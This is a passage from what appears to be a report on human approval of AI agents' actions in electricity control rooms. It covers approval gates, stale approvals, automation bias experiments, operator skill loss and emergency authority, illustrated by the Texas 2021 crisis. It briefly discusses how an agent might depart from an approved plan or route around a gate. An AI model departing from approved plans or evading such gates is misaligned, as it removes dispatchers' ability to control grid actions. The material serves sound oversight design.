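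Only 180 of the 1,416 clean runs tested approval, which also limits the evidence for that rule. If a rule holds with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is *p*ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a lower bound on *p* of 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 99.79% for 1,416 runs but 98.35% for 180. The approval rule could therefore be breached as often as once in about 60 runs. The calculation treats the runs as independent, although many were repetitions of the same task.

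More runs of the same tasks would add little, because the gate is conventional software and applies the same checks whichever model is used. The larger risk is a programming error or a route around the gate that none of the tasks tested. Mylonas and colleagues assume that the gate is trustworthy and suggest formal verification as a next step, meaning a mathematical proof that the code follows its rules. Shivakumar and colleagues have proofs for the core of Agenra, but still have to trust the surrounding software and the descriptions of what each tool does.

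The Greek study does not show whether the approved actions were wise. Test software played the operator and approved proposals as part of the procedure, and the gated actions were computing jobs that could not affect the grid. In 3 of the 60 runs on ordinary approval tasks, the agent proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request named two. The gate correctly held these proposals as submitted. If an operator had approved one without noticing the missing line, the token would have been valid but the simulation would have been the wrong one. An approval gate cannot show how often people notice such errors.

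The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a typical answer took about two seconds, so slow software isn't a valid reason for a company to object to a gate. The main concern in a control room is how much of the operator's time the gate takes.

### Select-before-operate and repeating back

Control engineers separated preparing a command from carrying it out long before AI agents existed. With select-before-operate, the control system first sends a message that selects a breaker. The device in the substation confirms the selection, and the control system then sends a second message with the command to operate. The device operates the breaker only if the second message matches the selection and arrives before a timer expires. DNP3 and IEC 61850, two communication standards common in substations, both support this procedure.

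Select-before-operate catches corrupted messages and commands sent to the wrong device. Like a token, it has exact arguments and an expiry time. It cannot replace approval, because it does not require a second decision. An agent with the right credentials could send both the select and operate messages itself within a second.

People use a similar check for spoken instructions. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, known as COM-002, requires the receiver to repeat an instruction, though not necessarily word for word. The issuer then confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. If the receiver doesn't respond or understand, the issuer must take a different action. Companies must also specify when an instruction has to include the time, and agree on names for the lines and equipment that connect their networks.

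A US regulator, FERC (2015), approved the standard with a definition that separates commands from advice. An "operating instruction" is a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment, and a discussion of options does not count as one. Every failure to use the procedure in an emergency is a violation, but at other times enforcement allows for occasional lapses if the company trains and assesses its staff. The rule is partly a response to investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, who recommended tighter communication, especially during alerts and emergencies.

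Comments that NERC (2013) collected on a draft include the objection that this strict requirement to label an instruction and repeat it back can make an already precarious situation worse. An approval gate has the same drawback. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable when a line can bear its overload for 15 minutes, but not when equipment must respond within one second.

Repeating an instruction back also involves a second person. SnoPUD's *Communications*, from a public utility in Washington State, requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee who will operate the switch, and both must identify themselves. An employee who is standing beside the equipment and sees a problem can question an instruction even after hearing it correctly. A gate can confirm that breaker 27 is the one the dispatcher approved, but it cannot detect problems that its designers did not program it to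 check for.

### When an approval goes stale

Suppose the dispatcher approves opening breaker 27 at 18:02, but the switching also needs consent from a neighbouring company. At 18:04 another line trips, the one the town would depend on once breaker 27 was open. The neighbour consents at 18:05, the gate sends the command, and the breaker opens, cutting power to the town.

Every check described so far would have passed. The dispatcher had authority, her token was genuine and unused, and the breaker number had not changed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing an approved call as a snapshot so that its parameters cannot change while it waits. The state of the grid can still change during that time, and in this case the snapshot would have preserved a command that had become wrong.

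The obvious remedy is to make approvals expire. With a 60-second limit, the approval from 18:02 would have lapsed by 18:03, and the dispatcher would have had to review the proposal again. With a 300-second limit, it would still have been valid at 18:05. Very short limits, however, make the dispatcher repeatedly review proposals that are still sound.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals go stale with no attacker involved. The study took actions that were acceptable when first checked and tested them again eight simulation steps later, in five simulated computer systems that included a sensor network and a service that distributes jobs among servers. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions were no longer acceptable, depending on the system. A simulation step represents a different length of time in each system. The percentages do not transfer to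 control rooms, because a program gave the approvals and none of the systems was a power grid.

Another method calculates a separate expiry time for each approval by dividing the distance from a limit by the speed at which the measurement has recently been changing. In the overloaded-line case, the predicted flow of 480 MW is 20 MW below line B's limit. If that flow has been moving by 4 MW a minute, the approval would last five minutes. In the simulations, this method reduced stale approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. For the sensor network, the average performance score stayed at −960 with this method, while a fixed time limit lowered it to −1,200.

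This method also fails when a line trips, because recent changes in flow don't predict the trip, and an approval with five minutes left would still be valid at 18:05. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can outpace their estimate. The gate therefore needs to check again immediately before sending the command, using current measurements and breaker positions. That check would show that opening breaker 27 now disconnects the town.

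An approval still needs an expiry time even when the software runs a fresh check. The software can only recheck what it measures or models, while the dispatcher may have relied on something else, such as a telephone call about a maintenance crew. When the approval expires, she has to reconsider the decision, because such information may be out of date. The expiry period should start when the equipment takes the measurements. If the readings behind the proposal date from 18:00:30, they are already 90 seconds old when she approves it at 18:02.

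The gate also needs a planned response for when a check fails. Shraga and colleagues describe a "freshness contract" in which each approval records such a fallback, along with the action, the situation checked, the time of the observations, and a rule for expiry or rechecking. They warn that doing nothing is not inherently safe. In this example, line B remains overloaded after the gate refuses to open the breaker, and 18:05 is also the last moment when shifting generation could have solved the original problem. A better gate would cancel the approval and alert the dispatcher at 18:04, as soon as the other line trips, giving her another minute to choose.

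Even after a fresh check, perhaps a second passes before the breaker moves. Another failure could occur in that time, so protection relays still have to work independently of the approval system.

### Approving a plan or each step

Many remedies involve several commands. Shifting generation in the overloaded-line case requires the southern plant to raise its output by 100 MW while northern plants reduce theirs by the same amount. One approval should cover both instructions. If the dispatcher approves them separately and is interrupted after the first, the southern plant will raise its output without the matching reduction in the north, and other controls will have to absorb the surplus.

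Approving a whole plan also lets a person judge the combined effect of its steps. Opening either of two parallel lines may be harmless, even though opening both would overload a third. Someone approving one step at a time, each on a correct prediction, could discover the problem only at the second step. Six separate approvals at 30 seconds each would also use three of the 15 minutes available for line B.

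However, plans become outdated just as single commands do, and they have more time to do so. Agents also tend to revise their plans, because each result affects what they try next. For grid studies, Picault and Goubet propose that the user approve an initial plan and the agent seek validation again when it enters a new loop of actions. This suits a simulation, where a mistaken step wastes some computing time. On a live grid, the software would have to detect any departure from the plan without relying on the agent to report it.

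Approval of a plan can be binding if the plan lists every command with its exact arguments, order and conditions. The gate then issues a separate single-use token for each command, runs a fresh check before each one, and stops if the agent submits anything else. The plan needs safe stopping points, so that a refusal halfway through does not leave the southern plant raised and the northern plants unchanged. For a step that is hard to reverse, such as disconnecting customers, the company can require another decision when the plan reaches that step.

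If the dispatcher approves only a goal, such as bringing line B below 500 MW, she has not approved any specific action. The agent could pursue that goal by opening a breaker, changing a power plant's output or disconnecting a town. Her approval would then work as a standing permission to act, and the company would have to set limits on it in advance.

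## Whether human reviewers catch wrong recommendations

An approval gate can guarantee that no breaker opens without the dispatcher's decision, but it can't make that decision correct. The usual case for human approval is that a person checks every action and will therefore catch the AI system's errors. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The reviewer has time to check the proposal.
2. She has information that the AI system lacks.
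3. She can judge whether the proposal is good.
4. She is free to refuse it.
5. She stays attentive, even after hundreds of correct proposals.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on whether operators detect errors. Suppose an agent makes 200 recommendations a day and 2% are wrong. If operators detect 70% of the four errors, they carry out 1.2 wrong recommendations a day on average. If they detect 40%, they carry out 2.4. Halving the agent's error rate to 1% would also reduce 2.4 to 1.2, but only if operators still detected 40% of errors when errors were half as common.

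### Automation bias and complacency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two types of error that this bias leads to. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

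In the overloaded-line case, the dispatcher commits the first type of error if she opens breaker 27 even though a maintenance crew has told her that the town's other line is about to go out of service. The filter that hid the alarm about line B would lead her to commit the second type. Requiring her approval cannot prevent that error, because she has nothing to approve or refuse.

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring that develops when people rely on automation too much. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people who lose track of what the automation is handling and are unprepared when control returns to them. Fatigue and competing tasks make this worse. A complacent dispatcher may not have weighed the agent's advice against her own evidence, because she has stopped looking for any.

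Counting how often people accept wrong advice overstates automation bias, since some would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a stricter measure from medical research, which counts only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. Experiments that don't record a first judgement need a comparison group that works without AI.

### Time and outside information: an experiment with pilots

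In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared four versions of software that helps pilots decide where to divert. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots each used one version in three situations. Every version listed nearby airports on a tablet, with their weather, runways and distance. The first showed only this list. The second also recommended up to three airports once a problem occurred in flight. The third made no recommendations but highlighted possible drawbacks, such as a wet runway, from before the problem began. The fourth highlighted drawbacks during normal flight and recommended airports once the problem occurred.

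In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover was running out of capacity. The software had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used nothing outside the list. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was filling up.

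| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in another scenario, an engine failure, compared with the list alone |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The first two premises held in the Hamburg scenario. The pilots were under no time pressure, and they could get the missing information by asking one question. Most of the pilots who were given recommendations still didn't ask. Only two pilots in that group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

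Each group had only eight pilots, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the mistake as those with the list, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39. Only this difference was statistically significant, and the smaller increases with the other two versions could be due to chance. The recommendations also came from a scoring formula rather than a trained model.

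Recommendations do not always save time either. In a third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack, and pilots with recommendations took about as long as those with only the list because they had to check the advice. The same could happen on a grid. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests switching actions in under three seconds and leaves the operator to evaluate them. At three minutes each, 200 evaluations a day would take ten hours, and in an emergency several suggestions may arrive at once. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias.

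The pilots could get information from air traffic control that did not come from the software, but a grid dispatcher may have no such separate source. If she checks a proposal against the same state estimate the agent used, one bad breaker reading can make both the proposal and her check wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument and the ability to judge

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants that ran automatically and needed a person to take over when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, including the abnormal cases. Operators then lose the routine work through which they gain the skill to handle those cases.

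Bainbridge described several ways in which operators lose the ability to take over. Physical control skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may make a plant oscillate as a beginner would. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and classroom teaching without practice does not solve this. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those on manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it, but someone who must take over suddenly does not have that time. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations will not have.

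Bainbridge's argument also applies to the third premise. Companies often install a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. A person then cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why a person should overrule the computer when they disagree, and Bainbridge called the reviewer's job "an impossible task".

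However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An agent may compare hundreds of switching combinations, but the dispatcher only needs to run the chosen one through the network model to see whether every line stays within its limits. If the model is right, this check shows whether the proposal is acceptable, but not whether the agent left out a better remedy.

People can also work safely with tools that make mistakes. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers learn through daily use and from colleagues where their tools are dependable and where they are not, and develop workarounds. But *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) states that current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. Controllers have therefore had no opportunity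 to learn the weak points of AI advice in real operations. With a language-model agent, those weak points could also change whenever the supplier updates the model.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but a medical experiment suggests it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

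Other research suggests that automation bias may be weaker in a control room. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task, while the four that found no evidence of bias all tested experts on work that matched their jobs. Even in the studies that found bias, it was much weaker among experts working in their own field. The survey suggests that many of the other participants had no incentive to check the recommendations. This explanation doesn't fit the pilots well, since they were professionals making a realistic decision.

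Advice can also improve decisions overall while causing some new errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. If most advice is correct, average accuracy rises. A grid company cannot rely on the average alone, because the harm from one wrong switching action may outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones.

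### Refusing is not the same as catching errors

Operators normally have the formal right to refuse a recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from air traffic control in which the controller may accept a recommendation, modify it or override it with her own judgement, and a supervisor may switch the system off. Refusing can take more work than accepting, though. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A dispatcher also has to do more work to refuse a command than to accept it when the command is already loaded into the control screen.

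In simulations, however, air traffic controllers have readily rejected advice. The MUFASA research project gave controllers suggestions for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Some were the controllers' own earlier solutions, presented as automated advice. TU Delft, a Dutch university, reports that controllers rejected 61 of these 256 disguised solutions, or 23.8%. They may solve the same problem differently on different days, or dislike advice from any source, including a colleague.

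That result makes a high refusal rate poor evidence of careful review. A dispatcher who refused 23.8% of the 200 daily recommendations without regard to their quality would stop about one of the four wrong ones and turn down about 47 of the 196 correct ones. Each unnecessary refusal would also leave line B overloaded while she looked for another option.

Under-reliance on AI advice can be more common than over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with members of the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test omission errors, and neither group was doing its everyday job.

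Making advice resemble the operator's own style can reduce unnecessary refusals. In simulations with 34 controllers, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli found that the degree of personalisation affected both the controllers' performance and their acceptance of the advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, also describes better acceptance and performance when advice matched the controller's way of solving the problem. But an operator who accepts advice because it looks like her own work may also accept errors that look familiar, and an agent that imitates her habits is less likely to offer a useful second opinion.

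### Attention over a whole shift

Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information that rarely changes. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving a proposal takes more involvement than watching a dial, but reviewers can come to click "approve" just as automatically.

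In the invented calculation, one recommendation in 50 is wrong, so a dispatcher on an eight-hour shift would see one or two wrong ones among about 67. Wrong suggestions were far more common in the experiments. After the first ten cases, 30% of the suggestions shown to radiologists were wrong, and the pilots received a poor recommendation within three decisions. Reviewers could well miss a larger share of errors when only 2% of recommendations are wrong, since they would have more time to become complacent. The experiments were also too short to show how months of reliable advice would affect reviewers.

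Loss of skill takes even longer to appear. CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system experts, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. A dispatcher might review an AI agent's advice well in her first year of using it because she spent the previous ten years doing the analysis herself.

Trials with control-room staff have not yet filled these gaps. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an EU report on AI4REALNET's work to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from trials with operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, planned to integrate the project's components at RTE in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027. In the United States, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning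 Recommendations*, from PNNL, applies a method for measuring grid experts' trust and workload when an AI assistant helps them study possible failures in a simulated grid. Measuring trust and workload does not show how many wrong recommendations operators accept. There appears to be no published trial of this kind with rail dispatchers.

### The operator judges first

The software can withhold its recommendation until the operator has recorded her own decision. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier experiments that this and similar ways of making people think first are effective but unpopular, and that they give people no help in forming their first view. One pilot in their own study compared withholding the recommendation to a captain asking for the first officer's opinion before giving his own, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

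Deciding on a remedy before seeing the agent's proposal takes time that the dispatcher may not have. In the overloaded-line case, she could write down her preferred remedy during the first five minutes, but if the agent withheld its proposal until 18:04, she would have only a minute to compare the two before the deadline for shifting generation.

Helping operators prepare before anything fails may avoid this conflict. Pilots who had hints during normal flight often had an airport in mind before the heart attack occurred. When the software recommended the same airport, they decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who received recommendations without hints, although the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.073). A grid assistant could show the dispatcher at 17:30 which remedies would be available if line A failed, so that she would have her own plan to compare with the agent's.

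### Showing alternatives and uncertainty

An agent could show two or three remedies with their predicted flows and drawbacks, instead of one recommendation with supporting reasons. The dispatcher still wouldn't see any option the agent missed, so she also needs a way to enter her own remedy and run it through the same network model.

Explanations of how a model reached its answer have had mixed results, and can increase blind trust even among experts, according to Zhang and colleagues' review. Showing the model's confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it, but this only works if the confidence is accurate, and models can be confidently wrong. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for grid agents that could warn the operator in advance when they had low confidence in their actions. Each warning used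 up part of a limited attention budget, so an agent could not warn about everything. The competition modelled the operator's attention and did not test whether real dispatchers responded well to the warnings.

Of the 32 pilots, 17 wanted to know exactly what the software had taken into account, and far fewer asked how it worked. A proposal could therefore list relevant facts that the agent has not checked, such as "maintenance crews not considered". This may work better than a general warning, since the pilots already knew that the software ignored anything outside the list, and six of eight still overlooked the traffic.

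*Warning people about the risk of AI error* gives further reason to doubt that general warnings are effective. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Participants misclassified 32% of these samples if they had been warned about AI errors, 35% if they had not, and 4% if they worked without AI. In a second phase the warning made more difference, with error rates of 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones.

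Visual warnings can also cause errors. The pilots' software marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe, which made Hanover look better than it was.

### Planted test errors

A company that doesn't know which recommendations are wrong can't calculate how many of them its operators catch. It could find out by planting errors, such as having the agent occasionally propose a switching action that would overload another line. If the dispatcher approved the action, the action gate would have to block the command, and the screen would have to show immediately that it had been blocked, so that she didn't believe the breaker had opened.

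Even a fairly long test, with 50 planted errors, measures the detection rate only roughly. If operators caught 35 of the errors, the estimated rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%, which excludes 40% but not 60%. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the testers planted, and operators may be more careful when they expect a test.

Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. Planting errors during a real disturbance would add work at the worst time. Testing in a simulator avoids this problem and allows more tests, but operators know that no customers will lose power.

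### Regular manual work

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators where that is impractical. For a dispatcher with an AI agent, this would mean turning the recommendations off for an hour, studying the grid with conventional tools and choosing the actions herself. She would practise the analysis she needs to judge a proposal, as well as giving commands. The company would lose the agent's advice during that hour, and would have to schedule some of these hours for busy conditions if it wanted her to practise anything difficult.

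Simulators let operators rehearse rare events, such as the loss of two lines in quick succession. No one can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) likewise recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limitations of AI agents.

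Another approach returns work to people when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. It was tried with 14 professional controllers. The system could respond to a lapse during a shift, whereas a fixed schedule might give manual work to an operator who is already alert. But controllers would have to accept continuous monitoring of their brain activity, and a system that responds only to inattention would not give an alert operator the regular practice she needs to keep her skills.

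## Who may act outside the normal rules in an emergency

At 18:13 in the overloaded-line case, it is too late to shift generation, and the dispatcher has two minutes to relieve line B by switching or by disconnecting customers. She is not normally allowed to cut off tens of thousands of households, so she needs to know in advance whether she may do so in an emergency like this. Grid companies, airlines, railways and nuclear plants have rules that give emergency powers to people, and any emergency powers for an AI agent would have to fit in with those rules.

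Emergency rules must specify who declares the emergency, who may then act, which limits that person may set aside, and who must be told afterwards. The people in these roles can all be different. A supervisor might declare an emergency at 18:05 without giving the dispatcher any new power. Permission to disconnect customers doesn't also allow her to load line B beyond its owner's limits.

### Alert levels on electricity grids

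*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), whose current version dates from March 2021, sorts the condition of a transmission grid into five states. In the normal state, voltages, power flows and frequency are all within their limits, among other conditions. In the alert state, there are too few remedies for another failure, and in the emergency state, a limit has been breached. EUR-Lex's *network code on electricity emergency and restoration* describes the blackout state, in which part or all of the transmission system has stopped operating, and the restoration state, in which everyone aims to bring the system back and keep it secure.

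The company that runs the grid determines its state, so nobody has to wait for a government to declare an emergency. The company then has to tell others. In *System State Notifications*, the Belgian grid company Elia commits to informing its stakeholders and publishing a notice when its grid enters the emergency, blackout or restoration state. This commitment does not cover the alert state.

North America has a separate scale for shortages of power, called Energy Emergency Alerts. The organisation that keeps generation and demand equal in an area, the balancing authority, requests an alert. The reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, uses three levels to tell others how serious the shortage is:

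- **Level 1:** All available power plants are committed, and the area may fall short of its required reserves.
- **Level 2:** The balancing authority calls on customers to reduce their demand, draws on reserves, buys emergency power and prepares to disconnect customers.
- **Level 3:** The balancing authority disconnects customers or is about to.

The steps at levels 2 and 3 come from MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022), which cover a grid running from Minnesota to Louisiana. The governing standard is NERC's EOP-011. PJM (2026), a grid operator in the eastern United States, posted version 4 of the standard in June. That version requires each balancing authority to have an emergency plan that sets out who activates it. The reliability coordinator must review the plan beforehand.

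Declaring level 3 lets a grid operator disconnect customers but doesn't require it to. On 15 February 2021, SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, declared level 3 at 10:08 but didn't disconnect any customers until 12:04. ERCOT, the Texas grid company, had much less time that day.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

NERC and FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report* reconstructs the night of 14 February in Texas almost minute by minute. Extreme cold had frozen equipment at power plants and reduced the supply of natural gas. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 20:00, and from about 22:00 another 6,000 MW of generation failed within three hours. Texas could import little more than 1,000 MW from neighbouring grids.

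ERCOT is both balancing authority and reliability coordinator, so its operators could declare each level themselves. Their main trigger was the amount of reserve that would respond automatically to a fall in frequency. Level 1 applied below 2,300 MW, and level 2 applied below 1,750 MW or if operators could not keep the frequency above 59.91 hertz. In both cases they also had to expect no recovery within 30 minutes without emergency measures. Level 3 applied when the reserve was below 1,430 MW.

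| Time | Frequency (Hz) | What happened | Total demand ordered off | Time left before generators would trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:15 | 59.958 | ERCOT declares level 1 and calls on 847 MW of contracted demand reductions | 0 | – |
| 01:07 | 59.868 | ERCOT declares level 2 | 0 | – |
| 01:20 | 59.944 | ERCOT declares level 3 and orders 1,000 MW off | 1,000 MW | – |
| 01:26 | 60.001 | Frequency recovers briefly | 1,000 MW | – |
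| 01:45 | 59.820 | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW off | 2,000 MW | – |
| 01:50 | 59.496 | ERCOT orders another 3,000 MW off | 5,000 MW | – |
| 01:51 | Below 59.4 | Timers start at power plants | 5,000 MW | 9 minutes |
| 01:54 | 59.304 | Frequency reaches its lowest point | 5,000 MW | About 6 minutes |
| 01:55 | 59.306 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW off | 8,500 MW | About 5 minutes |
| 01:55 | 59.401 | Frequency rises above the trip level | 8,500 MW | 4 min 37 s when the danger passed |
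| 02:00 | Rising | ERCOT orders another 2,000 MW off | 10,500 MW | – |
| 02:02 | Above 60.0 | Frequency is back to normal | 10,500 MW | – |

The first disconnection seemed to have worked by 01:26. Then plants producing more than 1,500 MW failed or cut their output between 01:35 and 01:44, and the grid lost another 1,712 MW from five more generators by 01:49.

Timed relays protect generators from running too long at low frequency. If the frequency had stayed below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes, these relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the generation still running, and the whole Texas grid could have gone dark. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. At its lowest, it was also within a few thousandths of a hertz of the level at which other relays begin disconnecting customers automatically, and some of those relays had already cut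 off about 276 MW.

ERCOT's operators gave all five disconnection orders, and the chronology records no request for consent from a regulator or government official. They gave three of the orders, totaling 8,500 MW, in the ten minutes from 01:50. If each of those three had needed three minutes for outside approval, the combined delay would have been nine minutes, the same length as the relay timers.

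The operators decided how much demand to disconnect and instructed transmission companies, which chose the customers and opened the breakers under their own plans. Those plans protected hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas facilities that the investigators surveyed were not on the protected lists. The disconnections therefore cut power to some facilities that supplied fuel to power plants. NERC could not establish how much this reduced gas production, because the weather was cutting off facilities at the same time.

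The companies also struggled to rotate the outages among customers. By the evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW off, and at least 25% of demand had to stay in reserve for automatic disconnection, so too few other circuits remained to rotate. ERCOT's operators had ordered the right kind of action, but its effects depended on lists that other companies had drawn up months or years earlier.

The disconnections lasted nearly three days. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. Operators saved the grid that night by using emergency authority, but using it without need or for too long could do harm on a similar scale.

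Companies must report any emergency disconnection of 100 MW or more to the federal government. In the Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), the entry for Harris County, which includes Houston, begins at 01:20, the minute ERCOT gave its first order, and lists 4,966 MW and 1.39 million customers. The joint investigation concluded that the operators had implemented the emergency measures correctly. In June 2021, Texas passed a law that requires the state's utility commission to examine whether companies followed their disconnection plans, and requires at least one drill each summer and winter.

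### Limits that protect other people

In Texas the operators cut off customers to keep the grid within its physical limits. On 16 February MISO tried to avoid disconnections by exceeding a contractual limit, which required the agreement of neighbouring grid operators. The contract capped the power flowing from MISO's northern region to its southern one at 3,000 MW. At 17:50, an hour after two large generating units failed in the south, MISO asked the neighbouring operators to raise the cap to 3,700 MW.

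The neighbours studied the request for 20 minutes and refused because several of their own lines were already at risk of overload if another component failed. At 18:20 the flow exceeded the cap again, and at 18:40 MISO declared level 3 and ordered 700 MW of its own customers' load disconnected, the same amount as the increase it had requested. The flow was back below the cap by 19:00.

MISO could cut off hundreds of megawatts of demand on its own authority, but it needed permission to push more power through lines because the extra flow could have caused failures on grids whose condition its operators could not fully judge. The disconnection hurt only customers in MISO's area. MISO could wait 20 minutes for an answer because it still had another remedy, while ERCOT's operators had none left at 01:50.

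Some limits, such as the amount of pollution a power plant may emit, protect the public rather than equipment, and a grid operator cannot waive them. In the United States, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives that power to the Secretary of Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes it as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the country's electricity system operates.

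ERCOT used this route on 24 January 2026, before a winter storm. It applied in response to a letter the Secretary had sent two days earlier, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026), the Secretary determined that a statutory emergency existed in the ERCOT region and authorised ERCOT to direct backup generators at data centres and other large customers to run as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert. The order expired three days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). A second order, issued on 25 January, allowed specified power plants in Texas to run regardless of limits in environmental permits or state law. New England's grid operator received a similar order, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures New England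 and Texas Grids Amid Winter Storm Fern*.

ERCOT therefore needed two separate declarations before it could use the backup generators. The Secretary had to find that a legal emergency existed, and ERCOT's operators had to find that the grid was at or near level 3.

Other orders under the same section apply the word "emergency" more broadly. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) includes one from June that let Duke Energy run plants beyond their permit limits for 30 hours. It also includes consecutive orders, each lasting about 90 days, to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available after its owner had planned to close it in May 2025. The orders issued in May and August 2026 together cover 19 May to 14 November. Someone must reconsider an emergency power when it expires, but an expiry date does little to limit the power if the same official can keep renewing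 it.

### Pilots, signallers and reactor operators

Pilots have the widest personal authority. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* sets out the US rule, which makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Nobody else has to declare the emergency or agree to the action. Engine failure might justify descending through an altitude that air traffic control has assigned to another aircraft, but it would not excuse an unrelated breach earlier in the flight.

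The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) still require a pilot who departs from a clearance to notify air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance. Otherwise the controller would keep directing other aircraft around a flight path the pilot has abandoned. The FAA may also ask for a written report.

US airlines have a flight dispatcher on the ground who shares responsibility for the flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergencies*, a dispatcher who learns of an emergency that needs immediate action must inform the pilot and find out what the pilot has decided. If they cannot communicate, the dispatcher declares an emergency and takes whatever action seems necessary. The dispatcher and the pilot must each file a written report of any departure from the rules within ten days. The pilot's ten days start when the pilot returns home.

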